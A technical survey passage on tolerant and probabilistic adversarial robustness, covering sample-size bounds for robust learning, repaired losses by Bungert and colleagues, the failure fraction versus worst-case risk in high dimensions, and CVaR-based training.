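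Raman and colleagues illustrate the condition with linear classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin. G contains all shifts of size up to 3r, and G′ those of size up to r. Moving any shift in G′ a distance r further from the boundary gives the centre of a ball of radius r. This ball contains the original shift, lies within G, and never crosses the boundary, so G′ is r-nice. Their calculation is exact only for Euclidean distance, but it extends to other ℓp norms if the direction of the move is chosen to suit the norm.

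Covering the shifts up to 3r takes at most 7^d balls of radius r, so ln N is at most about 1.95d. These classifiers have VC dimension d, which gives a sample size of order d²/ε². Raman and colleagues call this close to the standard requirement, although it is larger by a factor of d. The example illustrates the condition more than it extends what ERM can do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that Cullina and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that robust ERM learns linear classifiers against balls from about d/ε² examples, with no tolerance.

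The table compares the tolerant learners for classes of finite VC dimension. Sample sizes omit constants, the δ term and some logarithms. D is the largest diameter of a perturbation set.

| Learner | Further assumption | Proper? | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturb and smooth, Ashtiani and colleagues (2022) | Some classifier has risk 0 at the larger radius | No | VC·(1 + 1/γ)^d/ε |
| Boost and smooth, Ashtiani and colleagues (2022) | None | No | VC·d·ln(1 + 1/γ)/ε² |
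| Tolerant robust ERM, Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Regular classifiers | Yes | VC·d·ln(dD/γ)/ε² |
| Robust ERM, Raman and colleagues | G′ is r-nice | Yes | VC·ln N/ε² |
| Robust ERM on a grid, Ashtiani and colleagues (2025) | None | Almost | VC·d·(ln(1 + 1/γ) + ln d)/ε² |

The grid learner checks only perturbations that lie on a fixed grid, then gives every other point the label of its nearest grid point.

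### Stricter targets in online learning

A stricter standard helps even when the learner only has to label unperturbed inputs. In online learning, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing it. If an adversary chooses the inputs, even thresholds on the interval from 0 to 1 are impossible to learn, because the adversary can always present the midpoint of the range where the threshold might still lie and declare the prediction wrong.

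*Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (Montasser, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy, 2025) compares the learner's ordinary mistakes with the lowest total worst-case loss at radius γ. If γ = 0.01, the adversary's trick of halving the range of possible cut-offs stops working after seven rounds. Every remaining cut-off is then within 0.01 of an input already shown, so the lowest worst-case loss starts to include errors too.

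The learner uses a finite set of points chosen so that every possible input is within γ of at least one of them, and it replaces each input with a nearby point from this set. It keeps a weight for each pattern of labels that the class can produce on the set. In each round, it predicts with a pattern drawn with probability proportional to its weight, then lowers the weight of every pattern that was wrong. For thresholds with γ = 0.01, a set of 50 points is enough, and over 10,000 rounds the expected number of mistakes exceeds the target by at most 222. The same theorem gives a new result for tolerant learning.

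Another of their targets counts an error whenever the robust margin m is at most some ε, with Gaussian shifts of standard deviation σ as perturbations. For a fixed class, number of rounds and bounded set of inputs, the excess over this target grows only with the square root of ln(1/(σε)). They prove that this logarithm is unavoidable for some classes.

For linear classifiers through the origin, the Gaussian target is the same as a worst-case target at radius σ·Φ⁻¹(1/2 + ε/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Slack in the failure fraction can therefore be converted into slack in the radius, and vice versa. A tolerance of 5% corresponds to a radius of 1.64σ and a tolerance of 1% to 2.33σ, so a learner that competes at ρ* = 0.01 but is measured at ρ = 0.05 is doing tolerant learning with γ = 0.41.

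## Which classifiers minimise these losses?

The guarantees so far compare a learner with the best classifier in a class, but do not describe that classifier. Suppose the learner knows the data distribution D and may choose any classifier. Under the ordinary 0-1 loss, the best choice is the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its more probable label. Bungert and colleagues studied which classifiers are best under losses on the failure fraction P. They found that undesirable classifiers can minimise such losses, and they proposed a fix.

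### Misclassified inputs that cost nothing

Their example has two inputs in the plane, one blue and one red, far enough apart that the discs of perturbed inputs around them do not overlap. A sensible classifier separates the discs with a line and labels one side blue and the other red. A second classifier does the same, except that a thin red spike reaches into the blue disc and covers the blue input, so the classifier mislabels it. If the spike covers 3% of the disc and μ is uniform, the failure fraction is 0.03, so the threshold loss at ρ = 0.05 is still 0. Both classifiers have a threshold risk of 0, so both are minimisers.

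The capped linear loss of the spike is 0.6, so the spike is now penalised. An error at the blue input alone still has zero loss, because a uniform μ assigns that single point probability zero. Any loss that depends only on P and is zero at P = 0 has this defect. The worst-case loss penalises such an error because leaving the input unchanged is one of the allowed changes.

If there are only finitely many possible inputs, a classifier can misclassify all of them and still have a threshold risk of 0. The error rate on unaltered inputs is more limited when the inputs are spread evenly over a large region. Perturbing a random input then gives a point whose distribution is also almost even, so this error rate is close to the average of P. If P is at most ρ everywhere, the classifier misclassifies at most about a fraction ρ of unaltered inputs.

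### The repair and the decision boundary

Bungert and colleagues replace a loss ℓ(P) between 0 and 1 with the larger of the ordinary loss at x and the loss on P:

max(1[h(x) ≠ y], ℓ(P)).

The spike then costs 1 at the blue input, and only the sensible classifier has risk 0.

For the threshold and capped linear losses, changing μ and ρ can have the same effect. The new distribution leaves the input unchanged in half of all draws and samples from μ in the other half, and the new tolerance is ρ/2. If the classifier is right at x, this halves both the failure fraction and the tolerance, so the loss stays the same. If it is wrong at x, the failure fraction is at least 1/2, which exceeds the new tolerance for any ρ below 1, so the loss is 1. With ρ = 0.1 and P = 0.06, for example, the capped linear loss stays at 0.6 if the classifier is right at x and rises to 1 if it is wrong.

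The repaired risk splits into two parts. Each input that the classifier mislabels has a loss of 1, and these losses add up to the ordinary risk. Each input that it labels correctly has a loss of ℓ(P), which is positive only if some of the input's perturbations cross the decision boundary. The second part therefore measures how much data lies close to the boundary, and Bungert and colleagues interpret it as a penalty on the boundary's length. The worst-case risk splits in the same way, and its second part is the probability that an input is correctly labelled but within reach of the boundary. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) shows a similar split for excess risk, the amount by which a risk exceeds its lowest possible value. Up to constant factors, the worst-case excess risk is the ordinary excess risk plus a term for "boundary susceptibility".

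The interpretation of the penalty as a length becomes exact as the perturbations shrink. If the perturbations are uniform on a ball of radius r and the boundary is smooth, the penalty divided by r tends to a constant times a weighted length of the boundary as r approaches zero. The weight is greater where there is more data. In more than two dimensions, surface area replaces length. The constant is 1 for the worst-case loss and depends on ρ for the others.

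On a line, an input at distance t·r from a single cut-off has P = (1 − t)/2. This exceeds ρ when t is below 1 − 2ρ, so the constant for the threshold loss is 1 − 2ρ. For the capped linear loss, the constant is 1 − ρ if ρ is at most 1/2. At ρ = 1/2, the threshold loss no longer penalises the boundary, while the capped linear loss still has a constant of 1/2. In high dimensions, both constants are much smaller for a given ρ, because most of a ball's volume lies close to any flat cut through its centre. With ρ = 0.01 and Euclidean balls in 3,072 dimensions (the number of values in a small colour picture), the constant is about 0.04 for the threshold loss and 0.05 for the capped linear loss.

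This limit applies to one fixed boundary at a time. Showing that the minimisers tend towards short boundaries would require a stronger kind of convergence, which Bungert and colleagues leave to future work.

A measure of perimeter should also be submodular, meaning that the perimeters of the union and intersection of two regions add up to no more than the perimeters of the two regions. Bungert and colleagues prove this for every loss that is a concave, non-decreasing function of P. The threshold loss can violate submodularity. Suppose ρ = 0.1, an input has label −1, and two separate regions each contain 8% of its perturbations. A classifier that outputs +1 on only one of these regions has loss 0 at the input, but one that outputs +1 on both has P = 0.16 and loss 1.

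### The repaired loss is still learnable

The repaired loss depends on the label at x as well as on the margin, so the theorem of Raman and colleagues on Lipschitz losses does not cover it directly. Their method still works, because

max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2.

The Rademacher complexity of a sum or difference is at most the sum of the two complexities, and by the contraction principle, taking an absolute value does not increase complexity. The complexity of a maximum is therefore also at most the sum of the two complexities. The ordinary loss contributes at most half of the bound for the class, and an L-Lipschitz loss on the margin contributes at most L times that bound, so the repair replaces L with L + 1/2. For the capped linear loss at ρ = 0.1, this change from 5 to 5.5 raises the leading term of the sample-size bound by 21%, but ERM still learns every class of finite VC dimension.

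The repair does not make the threshold loss learnable by proper learners. In the construction where they fail, every classifier labels the centres correctly and errs only on regions around them, so the original and repaired losses are the same on those data.

### Do minimisers exist?

A minimiser may not exist, because the risks of a sequence of classifiers may approach a value that no classifier reaches. Bungert and colleagues prove that a minimiser exists for every data distribution, with or without the repair, if the loss is a concave, non-decreasing function of P. The result covers the average loss, the capped linear loss, the L^q norms and the tilted loss with positive t. It does not cover the squared and exponential losses, which are convex in P, or the threshold loss, which jumps.

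For the threshold loss, their existence proof covers only soft classifiers. A soft classifier gives each input a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the probability of the label +1, while a hard classifier outputs one of the two labels. The soft version of P is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. A minimiser exists in any suitably closed class of soft classifiers, such as neural networks with continuous activation functions and bounded weights. Without a bound on the weights, a sequence of networks may have a limit that is not a network, as when the functions tanh(wx) approach a step function as w grows.

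Bungert and colleagues give an example to show why their proof does not work for hard classifiers under the threshold loss. A one-dimensional version of it has two equally likely inputs, 0 with label +1 and 0.8 with label −1, and uniform shifts of up to 0.5. The shifted inputs overlap between 0.3 and 0.5, an interval that contains 20% of each input's perturbations, and the tolerance is 0.18.

Suppose a classifier labels everything outside the overlap correctly and divides the overlap into narrow stripes, alternately +1 and −1. Each input then has P = 0.1 and threshold loss 0, so the classifier is a minimiser, however narrow the stripes are. As the stripes get narrower, the classifiers approach a soft classifier with the value 1/2 throughout the overlap. The natural way to turn this into a hard classifier is to output +1 wherever the value is above a chosen cut-off. But this gives the whole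 overlap the same label, so one of the inputs has P = 0.2 and the risk is 1/2. The striped classifiers are therefore minimisers, but thresholding their soft limit does not produce one.

This step works with the capped linear loss. The stripes have a loss of 0.1/0.18 = 0.56 at each input, so their risk is 0.56. Giving the whole overlap a single label produces a loss of 0 at one input and 1 at the other, so the risk is 0.5. In general, if the loss is concave and non-decreasing in P, the risk of a soft classifier is at least the average risk of the hard classifiers obtained with all possible cut-offs, so at least one of those hard classifiers has a risk no higher than the soft one's.

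Neural networks that output probabilities are soft classifiers, so the existence result for the threshold loss applies to them. But their soft risk can understate the risk a user faces after applying a cut-off to get definite labels. In the example, the soft classifier with the value 1/2 on the overlap has a threshold risk of 0, but applying a cut-off raises the risk to 1/2.

### Does the tolerance interpolate between ordinary and worst-case learning?

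Robey and colleagues wanted ρ to balance ordinary accuracy against worst-case robustness, and they solved one case in which it does. The inputs of the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with means c and −c and unit variance in every direction. The classifiers are linear, and the perturbations are uniform on a Euclidean ball of radius r smaller than the length ‖c‖. For ρ up to 1/2, the best classifier under the threshold loss outputs +1 when

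(1 − v/‖c‖)·(x·c) > ½·ln((1 − π)/π),

where π is the share of inputs with label +1, and v is the distance from the centre of the ball at which a flat cut removes a fraction ρ of its volume. At ρ = 1/2 the distance v is 0, which gives the Bayes classifier. At ρ = 0 it is r, which gives the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk. On a line with c = 2, r = 1 and π = 1/4, the best cut-off is 0.27 at ρ = 1/2, 0.46 at ρ = 0.1 and 0.55 at ρ = 0. If the classes are equally common, the right-hand side is 0 and ρ makes no difference.

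Linear classifiers cannot have the defect described above. If an input is on the wrong side of a flat boundary, more than half of any ball centred on it is also on the wrong side, so P is above 1/2. For linear classifiers and uniform perturbations on a ball, the threshold loss at ρ = 1/2 therefore equals the ordinary loss.

This no longer holds with curved boundaries. A classifier can be wrong at x but right on most of the ball around it. The threshold loss at ρ = 1/2 is then 0, while the ordinary loss is 1. Setting ρ = 1/2 does not give the average loss either. The table shows the losses at an input with P = 0.3, whose average loss is 0.3. It includes a value of ρ above 1, which makes no sense as a tolerance but can still be used in the formula for the capped linear loss.

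| Loss at an input with P = 0.3 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capped linear | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Repaired capped linear, x labelled correctly | 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Repaired capped linear, x mislabelled | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

As ρ grows, the repaired capped linear loss approaches 0 if the classifier is right at x and stays at 1 if it is wrong, so its limit is the ordinary loss. The original version approaches 0 in both cases, so its risk tends to zero for every classifier. Bungert and colleagues conclude that only the repaired family interpolates between ordinary and worst-case learning.

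This conclusion depends on which end point one wants. The original capped linear loss equals the average loss at ρ = 1, and its minimisers stay the same for larger ρ, because dividing P by a larger number does not change which classifier is best. The original family therefore connects worst-case learning with training on randomly perturbed data, but it never reaches learning from unaltered inputs, which Robey and colleagues had also set as a goal.

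### The limit of zero tolerance

As ρ approaches 0, the lowest capped linear risk approaches the lowest worst-case risk, with or without the repair. Bungert and colleagues prove this under mild conditions on μ, which hold for uniform distributions on balls. A particular classifier can have a much lower risk under the limiting loss than in the worst case, because isolated errors have probability zero. But if the learner may choose any classifier, it can correct such errors without changing P, so the two lowest risks are equal.

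The minimisers need not agree. In another example by Bungert and colleagues, three inputs lie on a line. With shifts of up to 0.5, one can place them as follows:

| Input | Label | Probability | Range of perturbed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 2/5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| 0.4 | −1 | 1/5 | −0.1 to 0.9 |
| 1.2 | +1 | 2/5 | 0.7 to 1.7 |

The ranges of 0.4 and 1.2 overlap, so no classifier can be robust at both. The lowest possible worst-case risk is 1/5, achieved by a classifier that outputs +1 from 0.7 to 1.7 and −1 everywhere else. This classifier is not robust at 0.4, the less likely of the two points.

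Suppose the classifier also outputs +1 at the single point 0.4. The input 0.4 has P = 0.2, so its capped linear loss was already 1 for any ρ up to 0.2, and mislabelling it does not increase that loss. A shift can move the input 0 to 0.4, but a uniform μ draws that shift with probability zero, so P = 0 at the input 0. The capped linear risk therefore remains 1/5, with or without the repair, and this classifier is also a minimiser for every ρ up to 0.2. However, its worst-case risk is 3/5, because an adversary can now move 0 to 0.4.

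The problem disappears if μ also covers the places where other data lie. Suppose every region near an input that has positive probability under the data also has positive probability under μ. Bungert and colleagues prove that the limit of a convergent sequence of minimisers then minimises the worst-case risk, after a correction on a set of probability zero. One suitable μ is an equal mixture of the uniform distribution on the ball around the input and the data distribution restricted to that ball. In the example, this μ moves 0 to 0.4 with probability 1/6, so the extra error now increases the loss. If the data have a density, a uniform μ already satisfies the condition.

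### Small perturbation sets

One can also keep the tolerance ρ fixed and shrink the radius r. Minimisers should then approach the Bayes classifier, because the loss at r = 0 is the ordinary loss. Morris and Murray (2024), in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, prove this for the worst-case loss and the repaired threshold loss. For the threshold loss, they must assume that minimisers exist and must allow corrections on sets of probability zero.

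Their proof considers a ball in which −1 is clearly the more probable label and supposes that the minimiser outputs +1 on part of it. Changing the output on that part to −1 lowers the ordinary risk in proportion to the part's volume, while any added loss arises only within a distance r of the ball's edge. When r is small enough, the reduction exceeds the added loss, so the minimiser cannot output +1 on any such part.

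Morris and Murray measure the distance between two classifiers as the greatest distance from a point in either one's +1 region to the other's +1 region. In d dimensions, this distance shrinks at least as fast as r^(1/(d+2)) as the radius r shrinks, provided that the class densities cross at a nonzero angle wherever they are equal. In two dimensions the exponent is 1/4, so reducing the radius by a factor of 10,000 reduces the bound only by a factor of 10. Morris and Murray expect the true distance to be proportional to r and attribute the gap to crude volume estimates in their proof. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) has since proved this faster rate for the worst-case loss when the Bayes classifier has a sufficiently regular boundary. It also bounds the distance for classifiers that minimise the worst-case loss on a finite sample.

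These results do not yet extend to the capped linear loss, because the proof by Morris and Murray requires an adversary to either succeed or fail at each correctly labelled input, with nothing in between. The capped linear loss has minimisers, but its rate of convergence is still unknown. A rate is known for the threshold loss, but there is no proof that there are hard classifiers to which it applies.

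### Looking for such images in CIFAR-10

Bungert and colleagues also checked whether trained networks misclassify images but correctly classify most perturbations of them. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with the original and the repaired objective, using CVaR of the cross-entropy loss for both. For every misclassified training and test image, they drew 100 random perturbations of up to 8 levels per pixel value and counted how many the network classified correctly.

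For the vast majority of these images, the network was wrong on all 100 perturbations. For others, the share it got right took almost every possible value, including nearly 100%. This happened with both objectives and at all four tolerances tested, from 0.01 to 0.5, and there was no strong evidence that the repair made such partly correct images rarer.

They attribute this to how training estimates CVaR, which is by averaging over a few samples instead of the full high-dimensional distribution. The estimate is certainly rough, since training drew 20 perturbations at a time, and at ρ = 0.01 the worst 1% of 20 perturbations is only a fifth of one perturbation. But this explanation seems incomplete. The repaired loss is never smaller than the ordinary loss at x, which needs no sampling, so a misclassified training image still has a positive loss however poor the CVaR estimate is. The test images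 were not in the training loss, so neither objective directly controlled the errors on them.

Even exact minimisation would not rule out such images. In the example with three inputs, the classifier that mislabels 0.4 minimises the repaired capped linear loss for every ρ up to 0.2, even though it is right on 80% of that input's perturbations. Moving the third input from 1.2 to 1.39 reduces the overlap to 1%, so at ρ = 0.01 a minimiser can mislabel 0.4 and be right on 99% of its perturbations. Bungert and colleagues cite a proposition to show that the repair prevents these cases, but the proposition excludes only misclassified inputs for which the classifier is right with probability 1 under μ.

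## How much protection does a low failure fraction give?

A low failure fraction protects a classifier against disturbances that resemble samples from μ, but can leave it almost defenceless against an adversary who searches for errors. The gap between these two kinds of protection usually grows with the number of dimensions in which an input can change. The Gaussian example of Robey and colleagues from the previous section shows this well because we can calculate every quantity in it.

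### The distance that a tolerance requires

In that example, the two classes have means c and −c, the classifiers are linear, and the perturbations are uniform on a ball of radius r. Suppose a classifier correctly labels an input at distance t from the boundary. Movement parallel to the boundary doesn't affect the label, so a perturbation causes an error only if it moves the input more than t towards the boundary.

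In high dimension d, a random perturbation usually moves the input only a tiny distance towards the boundary. Nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface. For d = 3,072, the size of a small colour picture, half the volume lies in the outermost 0.02% of the radius. A random perturbation therefore has a length close to r. The squares of its d perpendicular components add up to about r², so a typical component is only about r/√d. A random direction is thus almost at right angles to any given one, and for d = 3,072 about two thirds of random directions are within one degree of a right angle.

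The component towards the boundary is approximately normal with standard deviation r/√d. With Φ as the standard normal distribution function, the failure fraction is therefore

P ≈ 1 − Φ(t·√d/r),

and P is at most ρ when t is at least

v ≈ r·Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ)/√d.

The worst-case loss requires a distance of r. At ρ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the threshold loss requires a distance of only 0.23r for d = 100 and 0.042r for d = 3,072.

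If the two classes are equally common, the best boundary passes through the origin at right angles to c. An input's distance from this boundary, negative on the wrong side, is normal with mean ‖c‖ and variance 1. The risk is the probability that this distance is less than the required distance v, which is Φ(v − ‖c‖). The table gives the results for ‖c‖ = 2 and r = 1.

| Loss | Required distance | Risk |
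|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 0-1 | 0 | 2.3% |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.01, d = 150,528 | 0.006 | 2.3% |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.01, d = 3,072 | 0.042 | 2.5% |
| Threshold, ρ = 0.01, d = 100 | 0.23 | 3.9% |
| Worst-case | 1 | 15.9% |

When the classes are equally common, ρ does not affect the best boundary, so every row describes the same classifier and only the measured risk differs. An opponent who can search for a perturbation defeats this classifier on 15.9% of inputs, whichever objective produced it.

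### Two readings of the result

Robey and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive ρ, the gap between the lowest threshold risk and the lowest ordinary risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, but at ρ = 0 it does not vanish. They find the same pattern in linear regression with Gaussian features and call it "a blessing of high dimensions". In their view, the worst-case objective is needlessly conservative because it makes the classifier give up accuracy to guard against a small set of rare events. They also cite evidence that adversarial examples on real data come from regions of very small volume.

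The gap they measure, however, is a difference between two kinds of risk, not a loss of accuracy. When the classes are equally common, the worst-case objective does not reduce ordinary accuracy, because it selects the classifier that is also best on unaltered inputs.

When the classes are unequal, there is a trade-off between ordinary error and worst-case risk, but it is small in this example. If a quarter of the inputs have label +1, the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk has a worst-case risk of 12.7% and an ordinary error of 2.2%, compared with 13.4% and 1.9% for the Bayes classifier. The best classifier for ρ = 0.01 and d = 3,072 is almost identical to the Bayes classifier, so it avoids the increase in ordinary error, but its worst-case risk is also 13.4%.

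The opposite reading is that robustness to 99% of uniform noise demands almost nothing in high dimension. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, develop this view. They prove that if a flat boundary passes at distance t from an input, uniform noise from a ball of radius r crosses it with probability at most

½·(1 − t²/r²)^(d/2).

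For d = 3,072 and a boundary at a tenth of the radius, this is about one in ten million. At half the radius, it is below 10⁻¹⁹². An opponent who knows where that boundary is needs only half the allowed perturbation to reach it, yet no feasible amount of random testing would reveal the weakness. Lowering ρ therefore increases the required distance to the boundary very slowly. A tolerance of one in a million requires a distance of only 0.086r.

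Trained networks behave in a similar way. Sutton and colleagues trained networks to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and found small adversarial perturbations for about 90% of test images. They applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images. When the perturbations were up to five times as large as the smallest successful attack, the networks misclassified only 2.6% of the images at least once. When they were up to ten times as large, the share was 41%. For a standard network on ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 values, the share was 2.5% even at up to ten times the size.

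Sutton and colleagues trace the effect to the gap between the classes. If the classes touch, many inputs lie so close to the boundary that random noise reveals the classifier's vulnerability in any dimension. A modest gap removes these failures under random noise but leaves most inputs within reach of an attack, so a low failure fraction can make a classifier look safer than it is.

An adversary can exploit this by searching only some of the dimensions. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an adversary who finds the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space. For classifiers with linear or slightly curved boundaries, this adversary needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times the distance to the boundary. With m = 1 the factor is √d. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*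 (2015) had already reported this factor for linear classifiers under random noise. Searching a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions reduces the factor to 10.

For an input that only just meets the requirement at ρ = 0.01, searching a few random dimensions is enough to find an adversarial perturbation. The input is about 2.33r/√d from a flat boundary, where d is the input dimension, so a search over m random dimensions typically needs a perturbation of size 2.33r/√m, regardless of d. With m = 20, this is about half the allowed radius r, and the search almost always succeeds within that radius.

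Even these calculations overstate the protection the threshold loss gives, because they assume a nearly flat boundary. Without some condition on the boundary's shape, a low P does not guarantee any minimum distance from the input to the boundary, as the earlier spike example showed.

The two readings agree on the mathematics but assume different threats. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, associates worst-case robustness with security in malicious settings, and the failure fraction with reliability and safety in benign ones. If a camera suffers sensor noise or gradual wear, nobody is selecting the rare disturbances that cause errors, and engineers can reasonably accept a small failure probability. If someone is altering an image to get it past a filter, those rare disturbances matter most because that person is looking for them. The Gaussian example therefore supports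 the charge of conservatism only in benign settings.

### Repeated tries

Even an opponent who cannot search may be able to try again. If the failure fraction at an input is P, the probability that at least one of k independent perturbations causes an error is

1 − (1 − P)^k.

At P = 0.01, the chance of at least one error is 63% over 100 draws and 99% over 459. To keep it below 1% over a million draws, P must be about 10⁻⁸ or less. A tolerance therefore means little without an expected number of draws, which the threshold loss does not take into account. A classifier with P = 0.01 at every input has a threshold risk of 0 at ρ = 0.01, but it still makes about 10,000 errors in a million draws.

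The same arithmetic applies to language models in Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. There the randomness comes from the model's sampled output instead of a perturbed input. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a single output shows some unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the aggregate risk is the chance of at least one such output:

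1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)⋯(1 − pₙ).

With 100,000 queries at a probability of one in 100,000 each, the aggregate risk is again 63%. Jones and colleagues also track the share of queries whose probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the counterpart of the threshold risk. That share is zero here for any threshold above one in 100,000. Their experiments confirmed that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to elicit the behaviour.

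A small test may miss such failures, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They did not test cases where the kind of query changes between evaluation and deployment, and they note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. They also point out that searching for failures can find cases too rare ever to occur in practice. This supports Robey and colleagues' reading in settings where nobody is searching for failures.

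The formula for repeated tries assumes independent draws, but physical damage may persist from one try to the next. A scratch on a lens, for example, affects every picture the camera takes. If scratches cause an error on some input with probability 0.01, roughly one camera in a hundred fails on that input every time, while the others never do. The chance of at least one failure on that input therefore grows with the number of cameras sold, not with the number of pictures each camera takes.

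Retrying is also a problem for defences that add fresh noise at test time, because an attacker can resubmit the same input until the noise produces an error. Ahmadi and colleagues show how to remove this randomness by drawing the random choices once, before deployment, and outputting the majority vote over them. The number of choices their theorem requires grows with the logarithm of the number of possible perturbations. That logarithm is again about 8,700 for a small colour picture, and with the theorem's constants the vote would need millions of members, whereas their experiments used 11 networks.

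### Who chooses μ?

The designer chooses μ in the threshold loss, but natural or adversarial perturbations may not follow it. The earlier guarantee for robust ERM covers any μ fixed before the sample is drawn, but a measured failure fraction applies only to the μ used to measure it.

When the threat is natural, μ should describe what the system will encounter. Zhao calls μ an "input model" and connects it with the operational profile, a software reliability term for the distribution of inputs in actual use. Most research instead uses noise that is easy to sample but that few cameras produce. Robey and colleagues sample perturbations uniformly from a box that limits the change to each pixel value. The PRBench benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues, includes training with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, by Zhang and colleagues, uses a Gaussian centred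 on the input.

The choice of μ also determines how much a given ρ protects against a search. The factor 1/√d depends on the number of dimensions in which the perturbation varies, which need not be the number of pixels. Zhao lists work on semantic perturbations such as rotations and translations, which have only a few parameters. Suppose μ is uniform over rotations between −30 and 30 degrees, and the classifier fails only beyond some angle in one direction. A tolerance of 1% then requires it to classify correctly up to 29.4 degrees in that direction, close to the worst-case requirement of 30 degrees.

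With the box, the protection depends on the classifier. If a linear classifier weights all 3,072 pixel values equally, tolerating a 1% failure rate requires an input to be only 2.4% as far from the decision boundary as worst-case robustness would require. The figure is 98% if the classifier uses a single pixel value.

Larger noise can also compensate for the dimension. For linear classifiers and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, a 1% tolerance corresponds to the worst-case radius of 2.33σ given earlier, in any dimension. To cover attacks of size 0.5 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ must be about 0.21. Noise this large typically changes a pixel value by about 55 of the 255 levels, which makes the images much harder to classify.

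### An adversary who picks the distribution

Sometimes the designer knows several plausible distributions but not which one will apply. A camera might face fog, motion blur or sensor noise. The loss of Ahmadi and colleagues introduced earlier, which they call distributional adversarial loss, deals with this case. With U(x) as the family of distributions for the input x, it is

max over u in U(x) of Pr[h(z) ≠ y], with z drawn from u.

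Suppose the failure fractions are 0.1% in fog, 0.1% with blur and 10% with sensor noise. An equal mixture of the three has a failure fraction of 3.4%, while the distributional adversarial loss is 10%. For k distributions, the loss is at most k times the failure fraction under their equal mixture. Using this mixture as the single μ and dividing the tolerance by k therefore also protects against a short list of distributions.

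ERM learns the loss for every class of finite VC dimension. In the agnostic sample bound given earlier, the number of distributions k appears only inside a logarithm, so going from one distribution to a thousand raises the leading term by only about 70% at ε = 0.05. The computation grows much faster, because the learner must draw a thousand times as many perturbations of each input. In the realizable setting, the bound is of order

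(VC·ln(mk/ε) + ln(1/δ) + 1/ε)/ε,

where m is again the number of draws from each distribution for each input. The extra 1/ε inside the bracket means that this bound, too, grows at least as fast as 1/ε².

The family may even be infinite if k representative distributions approximate it. If every distribution in U(x) is within total variation distance ε′ of a representative, meaning that the two assign any event probabilities that differ by at most ε′, then training on the representatives adds at most ε′ to the error. Ahmadi and colleagues apply this to randomised smoothing, where an attacker moves x to x′ and the defender adds Gaussian noise. The single Gaussian around x then represents the Gaussians around all nearby x′.

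This guarantee is useful only if the noise is large compared with the attack. For an attack of size 0.5 and noise with σ = 0.25, the total variation distance is 0.68, so even a perfect result on the representative allows an error of up to 68%. With σ = 1 the distance falls to 0.20, but noise of that size obscures an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

The adversary in this loss chooses a distribution, but not the perturbation drawn from it. Giving it many narrow distributions brings it closer to a full search, but covering a ball in 3,072 dimensions with balls a tenth as wide takes at least 10³⁰⁷² of them. The sample bound contains only the natural logarithm of this number, but that is about 7,000, close to the 8,700 in the bound for robust ERM on small images. The learner would also have to draw perturbations from every ball, which is impossible.

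## How are these objectives trained, and what have experiments shown?

Engineers train networks for a low failure fraction P in two main ways. Sampling-based methods draw random perturbations of each training image and reduce the loss on them. Attack-based methods search for damaging perturbations, as adversarial training does. In most published experiments, attack-based training gives the lower P on images that the network classifies correctly, while sampling-based training preserves more accuracy on unperturbed images. The better approach overall depends on how a study counts misclassified images and how large its test perturbations are.

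### Why gradient descent cannot minimise P directly

In the earlier example, a threshold classifier with cut-off a receives the input 2, with label +1, under uniform shifts of up to 0.5. For a between 1.5 and 2.5, the exact failure fraction is 2.5 − a, which has slope −1, so gradient descent would correctly raise the cut-off. But for a neural network, one can only estimate P from random draws. With 20 draws, the estimate is the number of errors divided by 20. A tiny change in a alters none of the 20 predicted labels, so the slope of the estimate is zero except at isolated jumps.

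Knowing P exactly would not fully solve the problem. The threshold loss is flat on both sides of its jump, and the capped linear loss is flat once P exceeds ρ, so the inputs with the most failures would not influence training. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the CVaR of the smoother cross-entropy loss, which is the average loss over the worst ρ fraction of perturbations.

### The CVaR algorithm

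CVaR is the lowest value of α + E[(ℓ − α)₊]/ρ over all cut-offs α, so training has to find a cut-off for each image as well as the weights of the network. For each batch of images, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw M perturbations of each image from μ and compute the M losses.
2. Count the losses at or above the image's current cut-off α. If there are k of them, the slope of the formula in α is 1 − k/(ρM). Move α a small step in the direction that lowers the formula.
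3. Repeat these two steps T times, with new draws each time.
4. Update the weights by gradient descent on the excess losses (ℓ − α)₊, summed over the draws, divided by ρM and averaged over the batch.

With M = 20 and ρ = 0.1, ρM is 2. If five losses are above α, the slope is −1.5 and α rises. If none are, the slope is 1 and α falls. α stops changing when two losses are above it, and the weight update then averages only the gradients of those two losses. Finding α is a convex problem for any network, unlike finding the worst perturbation.

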